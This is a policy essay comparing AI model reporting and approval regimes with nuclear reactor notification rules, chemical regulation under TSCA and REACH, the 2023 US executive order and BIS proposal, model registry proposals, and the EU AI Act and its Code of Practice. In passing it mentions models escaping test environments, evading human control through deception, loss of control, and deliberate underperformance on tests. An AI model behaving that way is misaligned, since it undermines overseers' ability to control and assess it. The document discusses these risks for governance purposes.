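Once a reactor is running, its operator must telephone or message the NRC when something goes wrong. The eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines. The operator has one hour after declaring an emergency, four hours for events such as a shutdown required by the plant's licence conditions, and eight hours if a main safety barrier has seriously degraded. The eight-hour deadline also covers conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if it was not needed at the time. During an event, the operator must also report any plant behaviour it does not understand. The eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery.

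The NRC says the deadlines are short because it may have to act immediately to protect the public, or may need accurate information to answer public concern. Both reasons would apply to an AI model that had broken out of a test environment. But the NRC now thinks it has been asking for too much. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* proposed dropping reports on events that are unimportant to safety or need no prompt action. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists changes to the same reports among the agency's September 2026 plans.

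An AI developer would find it harder than a reactor operator to know when to report. A reactor has a few defined safety functions, such as shutting down and removing heat, which instruments monitor constantly. A hosted model answers millions of requests, and a harmful answer may look like any other in the logs. For many AI incidents, the reporting deadline would have to run from discovery, which gives a developer little incentive to look for them. A regulator could counter this by requiring the developer to monitor certain kinds of use.

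### Which changes need fresh approval

Reactor operators replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update software throughout a plant's life. The eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lets them make these changes without asking the NRC, unless a change would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. The table combines the criteria into five groups and lists a possible AI counterpart for each.

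| The operator needs approval first if a change would | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Make an accident or malfunction in the safety analysis more than minimally more likely | An update makes the model easier to trick into helping with a cyberattack |
| Make the consequences more than minimally worse | The model can now run commands itself, where before it could only suggest them |
| Create the possibility of a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | The model gains a dangerous ability that the developer had not assessed |
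| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The developer loosens the filters or the security around the weights |
| Depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis | The developer replaces the test on which the approval depended |

The operator applies the criteria itself. It must write down why a change does not need approval, keep the records and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC can therefore discover later that the operator judged wrongly, which gives the operator a reason to be careful.

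For AI models, this approach has an advantage over the FDA's change plans, which require a company to predict its changes. A reactor operator only has to compare each change with the risks already analysed. An AI developer rarely knows a year ahead what its next update will contain, but it can test the update when it is ready.

The comparison depends on a thorough safety analysis of the original product, and most AI models lack one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes adopting the safety case, a method used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A developer with a safety case could check whether the argument still holds for each update. For a general-purpose model, the argument would have to be limited to dangers that do not depend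 on the setting.

A "more than minimal" increase in risk is also hard to judge without a starting figure. The NRC's modernisation proposal would let operators use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal, which makes sense for plants with long records of equipment failures. An AI developer could compare two models' scores on the same test, but would not know how a five-point rise on a hacking test changes the number of successful attacks. A summary every 24 months would also be far too slow for AI, because a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

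### Chemicals: one input, many industries

An industrial chemical resembles a general-purpose model more closely than an aircraft or a reactor does. The same solvent may go into paint, glue and cleaning fluid made by companies its manufacturer has never dealt with. Regulators have to make decisions about a chemical before most of the products that will contain it exist.

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical, according to the EPA's *Legislative and Regulatory Authority for Reviewing New Chemicals under TSCA*. The notice covers the chemical's identity, planned production, uses, releases into the environment and human exposure. The section on uses has become more detailed, according to the EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under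 the Toxic Substances Control Act*. The company estimates what percentage of production will go to each category of use, and describes the products and how people will apply them, such as by spraying indoors or brushing outdoors. It has to supply only what it knows or can reasonably find out. The EPA warns that it may fill gaps with default values, which gives companies a reason to provide actual figures.

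This is legally a notice, but it now works as approval because the EPA must decide on the risk before manufacture can start, even if that takes longer than 90 days. Unless the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, it can impose conditions or prohibit manufacture.

The EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains that these conditions bind only the company that sent the notice, so a competitor could make the same chemical without them. The EPA therefore usually adds a "significant new use rule" that applies to every manufacturer and processor. Under the EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2025), for example, anyone who wants to make or process one of the listed chemicals for a designated new use must notify the agency at least 90 days ahead. The EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2022) states that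 the new use cannot begin until the agency has reviewed it. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, describes proposed rules for 89 substances under which even leaving out certain protective measures would count as a new use.

This approach could avoid the FDA's problem with general-purpose models, where a list of approved uses would be either endless or too short. A regulator could allow ordinary use of a model and list only the uses that need a new notice, such as controlling part of a power grid or running the model without its safety filter. The rule would bind every company that used the model, including those that had downloaded it. The regulator would still have to identify the dangerous uses in advance. It would also have to define when a fine-tuned model is still the same model, which is harder than deciding whether two chemicals are the same.

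Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the EPA exempts some chemicals made in small volumes from full review. In December 2024 it ended this exemption for new PFAS, often called "forever chemicals", and for other toxic substances that persist and build up in living things. Even a small quantity of such a chemical can do harm for a very long time. Open-weight models also persist, so there is a case for giving them a lower compute threshold than hosted models. The Act may soon change. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates have urged the Senate not to weaken it.

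### REACH: safe-use conditions that travel with the product

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, gives more of the work to companies. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data. Larger tonnages require more data, much as duties on AI developers rise with training compute. The agency first checks only that the file is complete, and the company may start making or importing the substance after three weeks if the agency does not object.

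At ten tonnes a year or more, the company must also assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company must describe safe conditions for each use it knows about. A description might limit a solvent to four hours' use a day in a ventilated room. The company sends customers these descriptions, called exposure scenarios, with the safety data sheet, and customers who resell the substance pass them on.

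Suppose a firm wants to spray a solvent that its supplier has assessed only for use with a brush. It can ask the supplier to assess spraying. The supplier may refuse on health or environmental grounds, but must then explain its reasons in writing to the firm and to ECHA. The firm can also switch to another product or keep using a brush. If it still wants to spray the solvent, it generally has to do its own safety assessment and report the use to ECHA. A user must also tell the supplier if it learns of a new hazard or finds that the recommended protection does not work.

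A similar system for AI would help in cases like the hospital's missing drug allergy, where no single company knew enough to find the cause. The developer would state the conditions under which it had tested the model, such as a doctor checking every letter. A software firm that wanted to send letters unchecked would have to test that use itself and report it to the regulator. If a letter omitted an allergy, the firm would have to tell the developer. REACH goes further than the EU AI Act's documentation duty because it requires users to report when they depart from the supplier's conditions.

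REACH depends on physical deliveries. Every drum of solvent comes from a supplier, who can attach a data sheet and whom the user can contact. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who downloads it from a public website, and has no contract with them. Chemists can also measure how much solvent a worker breathes in and compare it with a known harmful dose, but there is no accepted unit of exposure for AI.

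The timetable is also slow. After receiving the data sheet for a registered substance, a firm has six months to report a use outside the supplier's conditions and twelve months to complete its own assessment, by which time a software company may have replaced the model.

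## The 2023 US order on reporting during training, and research designs for reporting

In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden told the Department of Commerce to require reports from developers that were training very large AI models or planning to. He wanted the US government to get early notice of these models, similar to the notice the EPA gets at least 90 days before a company makes a new industrial chemical.

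Congress had passed no law on AI models that would support this demand. The order therefore relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act includes a power to collect information about industry, which Commerce already used to survey production, staffing and supply chains. Because the statute already existed, Commerce could start quickly, and the order gave it only 90 days to do so. But the power covered only collecting information, so Commerce could not use it to stop a training run or a release. A later president could also cancel the reports without asking Congress.

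### What developers had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) covers "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer adds filters to block dangerous requests. This is sensible, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

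The order also set interim reporting thresholds based on training compute. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in:

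10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

This is just under 12 days, or about 23 days at half speed. The government could therefore learn from the cluster reports which companies were able to train a reportable model, even if they had not yet announced a plan to do so.

The developer's own reports covered three subjects:

- Training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers.
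- Who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them.
- The results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the order required developers to report the results of any tests of their models relating to biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, point out that the order did not require developers to run any tests. A developer that had not tested its model for help with biological weapons therefore had no result to report.

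The list also leaves out customers and uses. Commerce might have learned how well a model could attack a computer network, but not that a hospital planned to use it to write discharge letters. The omission fits a statute about national defence, but it meant the reports would contain little about risks that depend on where a model is used.

A separate part of the order used emergency economic powers to cover foreign developers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that rented their computers to train a large model. Carpenter and Ezell suggest a similar role for data centre operators.

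### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, then drafted a permanent reporting system. Under its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to email the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

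| What the company sends | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of current activities and plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to the bureau's questions | Within 30 days of receiving them |
| Corrections to an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 days |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Within 7 days, unless the bureau grants an extension |
| Confirmation that it has nothing to report | Each quarter for seven quarters after its last notice |

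The notice could be short, since the bureau would get most of its information by asking questions. Its questions would cover the order's three subjects and anything else that concerned the model's safety or national security.

The six-month look-ahead is important because a training run can be shorter than a quarter. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to start a four-week run on 1 June. Its notice is due on 15 July, about two weeks after the run ends, and its answers are not due until mid-August. If the company had planned the run by 15 April, the bureau would have known about it before training began. Developers would rarely decide so late, because they have to book the chips well ahead.

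The proposal also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits a second and no longer required the machines to be in one data centre, which would bring in companies that link several sites. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

It expected the rule to apply to zero to 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is little for a frontier developer.

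Some critics still thought the rule was too demanding. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argued that computing thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The objection about burden was not strong at the time, because all or virtually all models then in use were below the threshold. Concern about missed models has grown stronger since, as Anthropic's 2026 models show.

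The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* went further, asking that companies disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. The bureau's proposal had no such duty, so a company that found something alarming on 16 April could have waited three months before reporting it.

### What the government had collected by January 2025

The rule was still a draft when the order ended, but the bureau had already begun to collect information. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House said that month that reporting had begun. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, interprets this as a reference to the survey. About a year after the order was issued, the US Department of Commerce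 said that companies had given it their red-team test results and their plans to train powerful models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing the survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how complete the answers were or whether the government acted on them.

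### Which information should go to whom

Under the order, developers reported only to the government. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers also report to one another and to independent experts. Much of the design addresses the reasons a company might have for not reporting.

Only the government would receive the most commercially sensitive information, including the architecture, data, computing power and methods of current and upcoming training runs. It would also receive usage statistics and a list of the fields in which people use the model or are likely to. The usage information would give officials some idea of what a general-purpose model is for, which the 2023 order did not.

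Other developers and the experts would see safety test results, reports of harm and near misses, and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or weapons development. They would also see how each company tries to prevent harm, including cases where its procedures failed.

In biology, for example, a developer would give only the government a list of all the biological data used in training. It would tell the wider group whether the model could explain how to obtain or make a dangerous pathogen, and how much the model added to what people could do without AI. It would also say whether it had kept certain papers and laboratory protocols out of the training data.

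Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which gives each company a reason to join. Several other measures protect the contributors:

- An incident report describes the dangerous use but leaves out the model's architecture, data and training methods.
- A developer can send information about dangerous abilities to some government agencies and not others.
- Other developers and experts may receive reports without the company's name, while trusted government bodies see the name.
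- In a voluntary system, developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

If reporting became law, Kolt and colleagues would add penalties for false reports, which auditors could help detect. They leave some practical questions open, such as how to handle a new way of making a model follow instructions, which is both a safeguard to share and a trade secret to protect. They also do not settle whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

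The design does little for downstream companies. For example, the software firm that builds the hospital's letter-writing tool would receive nothing, because it does not develop frontier models.

### A register of models before release

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that each country keep a confidential database of frontier models. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. Registration is a form of notification. They reject licensing and compulsory safety standards for now because they consider tests and good practice still immature.

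A model would qualify in any of four ways: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data, 10^12 parameters active while it runs, or 10^23 operations combined with training data or proven abilities in a high-risk field such as biological weapons or hacking. Having several triggers makes a difference. A model with only 10 billion parameters, trained on 10^14 tokens, would use about:

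6 × 10^10 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below even the EU's threshold, but the developer would have to register the model because of the amount of data.

| Subject | What the developer files | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company and model | Legal name, contacts, model and version names, release date and market status | Ownership and revenue |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, data or code | |
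| Size | Total and active parameters | |
| Training compute | Total operations, including fine-tuning, to within 10 per cent | |
| Training data | Number of tokens to within 5 per cent, and types of data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General design, types of layer, inputs and outputs | Details that would let a rival copy the model |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
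| Security | Protection of weights, code and private data | |
| Tests | Methods and results of tests already done, including successful attacks | Any test the developer did not run |
| Purpose | Main purposes and other major uses found in development | A full list of possible uses |
| Monitoring | What the company watches for after release, and what triggers a response | |

Developers would check their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues think the quarterly reports BIS proposed would put constant pressure on companies and reveal little more about safety. That seems overstated, because the quarterly email could be very short.

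To limit paperwork, a developer could group similar models into a family. The developer would file a full new entry only when a version exceeded all earlier ones in the family by, say, 20 per cent in size, compute or data. Smaller updates would need only a name. Like the FDA's comparison route for devices, this rule could miss a new ability in a version that looks much the same.

Developers that failed to register could face fines based on their turnover, but the main pressure would come from customers. Businesses would have to check that any model large enough to require registration was on the register, and could be fined for using one that was not. The public could search the register only to see whether a model was on it. The hospital's software firm would know that the developer had filed its test results, but could not read them.

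Filing just before release gives the government more accurate information than filing before training, and spares developers from registering experiments they later abandon. But a model that a company uses only internally would never appear in the registry. McKernon and colleagues accept that theft or loss of control could cause harm before release, and say that governments should eventually monitor development too. The 2023 order was stronger than the registry on this point because it covered reporting during training.

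### Secrecy, liability and the ability to use reports

Both designs protect trade secrets fairly well, one by keeping training details from competitors and the other by requiring too little detail for anyone to copy a model. Removing a company's name is less reliable because, as Kolt and colleagues concede, readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran, and there are few frontier developers.

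A leak could be more dangerous than losing a trade secret, because it might show criminals which models are most useful for an attack. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. They would therefore leave out data centre locations, which the order had required. Omitting them reduces what a thief could learn but makes a developer's compute figures harder to check.

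Companies may also fear that their reports will be used against them. The US constitutional protection against self-incrimination covers people, not companies, so a company could not refuse to report on that ground. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. They suggest "safe harbours" that would protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports.

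The effect of a safe harbour would depend on its scope. Suppose a developer reports that its model often leaves allergies out of summaries, and a patient is later harmed. A broad safe harbour might prevent the patient from using the best evidence that the developer knew about the problem. A narrower one could keep the report out of court but allow the original test records. Neither would make a reluctant company run the test. The EU AI Act deals with that more directly, by requiring evaluations of models with systemic risk.

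It is less certain that agencies could use what they received. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body needs secure storage, technical skill, the authority and resources to respond, and independence, and they acknowledge that building all this will take significant time and talent. In the meantime, they would send reports on biology or hacking to agencies that specialise in those subjects, and have outside experts advise. McKernon and colleagues oppose outsourcing the registry, arguing that officials would learn by running it. Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build this capacity quickly.

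Officials could plausibly learn by doing, but in the first years they would only partly understand the reports, much like FAA staff with the 737 MAX. They would also need some way to act on an alarming report. The BIS proposal allowed BIS only to ask more questions, and under the registry proposal a developer could file one day and release the model the next.

### What later laws kept

The order is no longer in force, but several US laws, including California's SB 53, use its threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. Like the order, it requires quarterly reporting and gives the government some information before release, but it does not require advance notice of training plans. Its main report is due by release, as in the registry proposal, but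 developers must publish it.

The EU AI Act, which European lawmakers had been working on since 2021, overlaps with the order. Smith and colleagues list several duties in the Act that go further than the order, including reporting serious incidents and giving information to companies that build on a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, revives the idea of a registry.

The federal government has not restored compulsory reporting. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2026 executive order on advanced models as voluntary. In December 2025, the White House told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (*Executive Order 14365*, 2025).

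## The EU AI Act before and at release

In the EU, a developer's duty to report is set by statute, so a new leader cannot cancel it overnight the way President Trump cancelled the 2023 US order. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission, test the models and limit their risks. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines and specifies what the reports contain. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

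### Two tiers of model

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. A model with 8 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion training tokens just reaches that figure. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the Commission's guidelines as excluding models that can only do a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

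Article 53 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act* reproduces, gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

- Keep technical documentation up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
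- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

The upper tier consists of models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission can therefore move a model into the upper tier because of how widely people use it, which becomes clear only after release.

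artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must: evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

### A threshold under review

The Act directs the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, and the Commission can do so without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The European Commission (2025) has published six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming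 test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

The threshold appears to have stayed at 10^25. In May 2026 the Commission's page on the obligations still gave that figure and described it as "currently under review". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published on 30 July, does not mention a new one.

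Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would probably exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which by the company's own account used less compute than that. The Commission could still argue that a model below the threshold had high-impact capabilities, but it would need evidence of what the model can do, which it would often get only after release. The drawback of leaving the threshold unchanged is that the AI Office will receive files on many models that are well behind the frontier.

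### Notification before training ends

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) notes that a developer can learn before training ends that its model will meet the compute threshold. It adds that early notice is especially important for models the developer plans to release openly, since compliance is harder to secure after release.

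The notification must include the estimated training compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land. The developer can also argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. Developers whose models cross the threshold but are no more capable than last year's have an obvious reason to seek this exemption, but if tens of them succeeded, exemptions would become the norm.

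If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk once it finds out. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

The EU duty is triggered by an event, unlike the quarterly reports in the 2024 US proposal, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for the next quarter to hear of a large training run. But the notification mainly covers the model's size. Information about security and dangerous abilities comes later, under the code of practice.

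### The Code and the safety framework

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or when a developer must finish it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, provides much of this detail. Companies can sign it voluntarily and rely on it to demonstrate compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out its ten commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

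A company that signs must first write a safety framework, its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks across its models. The framework sets out:

- the points at which the company will run lighter tests
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and what protections each level of risk requires
- when it expects to build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now
- who in the company is responsible
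- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead

The forecast of future risk levels is more informative than a compute figure. The AI Office could learn from it that a company expects its models to become much better at hacking within a year, even if the next training run is no larger than the last.

The company's own managers must approve, or "confirm", the framework within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

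During training, the company runs light tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points". It can define these by date, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. It has to justify its choice in the framework, but the Code does not fix how often the trigger points must occur. For example, a company might run a short test of the model's hacking ability each time it doubles the training compute, and another before it lets its staff use the model. If the results are worrying, it has to test more widely or start a full assessment.

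The Code also requires a company to protect unreleased weights from theft by its own staff and by criminals comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must keep this protection in place until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company is exempt if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

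### The full assessment

Before release, the company must complete a full risk assessment. It begins by identifying risks. Four are compulsory:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

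The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then describes how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", which is very loose by the standards of aviation.

The requirements for the tests themselves are stricter. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need enough time and access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Some testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal abilities nobody had thought to look for.

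The four compulsory risks do not depend on who buys the model, so a developer can test for them without knowing its customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for approval at release relied on much the same idea. The developer must also test the model with the tools and added software it expects users to have, so the tests take some account of later use. They still do not cover most ordinary errors. A model that drops a drug allergy from one discharge letter does not present a systemic risk. If it did so in thousands of hospitals, the error might count as a risk to public health, but the developer would have to foresee the problem before any hospital had used the model. In most cases, the software firm would have to rely on the documentation it receives under Article 53.

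### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For hacking, one tier might cover models that help an expert work faster, and the next might cover models that let a novice break into a defended network. The company must also explain why a model at a given tier is acceptable with the planned safeguards.

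The provider must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something or users may get round the safeguards. For example, if its limit were a model succeeding at 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, it might apply a cut-off of 40 per cent. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

The company may release a model, develop it further or use it internally only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. But the Code does not require the full assessment to be complete until release, so a company could use a model internally for months after only light tests. The Act's exemption for research and development also complicates any duty that applies before release.

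This acceptance decision resembles an approval that the company grants itself. Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA had a similar conflict of interest. The Code addresses this by dividing responsibilities. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development, and a board committee or independent body oversees the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for this measure and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. The separation should make it easier for someone to object to a release, although the risk executive still works for the company that wants to sell the model.

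Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly define safety and compliance by their own criteria. According to the paper, they decide which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not compel them to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is too strong for companies that have signed the Code, because they must explain to the AI Office why they judged the risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. The paper is more convincing when it argues that if two companies draw their risk tiers differently, the AI Office cannot easily tell which has accepted more risk. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

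### Outside evaluators, and when a company can do without them

For each systemic risk, qualified outsiders must evaluate the model before release, in addition to the developer's own tests. They need expertise in the risk and in testing models, proper information security, and independence from the developer. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify, but the Code gives no percentage. The AI Office has held a workshop on this question and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

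A company can go without outside evaluators if it cannot find any. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify the evaluators it finds. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is practical because few organisations can test frontier models for biological or cyber risks, but it also weakens the duty, since the company itself judges how much the missing evaluation matters.

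The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares its new model with a reference model, separately for each risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full assessment, with its report already submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model in detail, which in practice usually means it built the model itself.

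The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards could materially increase the risk.

This saves developers a lot of repeated work when they release a cheaper, smaller version of an existing model. A new frontier model should rarely qualify, because developers usually build each one to be more capable than the last.

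The rule could still allow the "predicate creep" that reviewers found in medical devices. Suppose a company releases five models, each scoring two points higher on a hacking test than the one before. It might call every increase minor, yet the fifth model would score ten points above the original reference. Each model would have passed the company's own full assessment before becoming the next reference, but none of the five would have needed outside testing. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

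### What a model report contains

The company documents the assessment in a model report for the AI Office. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail. The table groups the report's main contents.

| Subject | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| The model | Its architecture, abilities, training method and data, the versions on offer, and how it differs from the developer's other models |
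| Use | How people have used it and are expected to use it, including to develop or oversee other models |
| Intended behaviour | The principles it should follow, how it ranks conflicting instructions, topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (standing instructions it receives before each conversation) |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and how the company decided to go ahead |
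| Conditions that would void those reasons | Foreseeable circumstances in which the justification would no longer hold |
| Risks | The risks identified, estimates with and without safeguards, and assumptions about how others will use the model |
| Tests | All relevant results, how testers obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Safeguards | Safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures |
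| Outside checks | Available reports from evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no evaluator took part |
| Next six months | How the company plans to develop the model further, and what new safeguards it intends to add |
| Wider changes | Discoveries that affect risk more generally, such as a new way to make models more capable |

The conditions that would void the justification may be the most useful part. A company might state that it assumes users cannot switch off the filter, or that no one gives the model access to laboratory equipment. If such an assumption stops being true, the company must update the report. A reactor operator likewise compares each change with the original safety analysis. The AI Office can also check these specific conditions, even though nobody knows every way the model will be used.

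The sample outputs let officials see how the model behaved, instead of relying on the company's score. Five samples will miss most rare behaviour, however. If 2 per cent of the outputs in a test are dangerous, the chance that at least one appears among five random samples is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

That is about one in ten. The AI Office would need 149 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. It can ask for a larger number, and the company must in any case include outputs that materially affect its understanding of a risk. Officials should therefore routinely request more samples for the most dangerous abilities.

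The public sees much less, because companies must publish summaries of their framework and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

### From compute plan to release

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer fixes its plan for a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Training will take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer knows at once that the model will cross the threshold. Pre-training on 10,000 H100 chips will start on 1 April and take four weeks, and the developer wants to release the model on 1 July.

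| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer fixes its compute plan |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| April | Pre-training, with light tests at the developer's trigger points |
| 12 April | Last day to confirm the safety framework, if the developer notified on 15 March |
| 19 April | Last day to give the AI Office the framework, if the developer confirmed it on 12 April |
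| May and June | Post-training, outside evaluation and the full risk assessment |
| 1 July | Release, with the model report due by the same day |
| 22 July | Last day for the full report if the 15-business-day extension applies |

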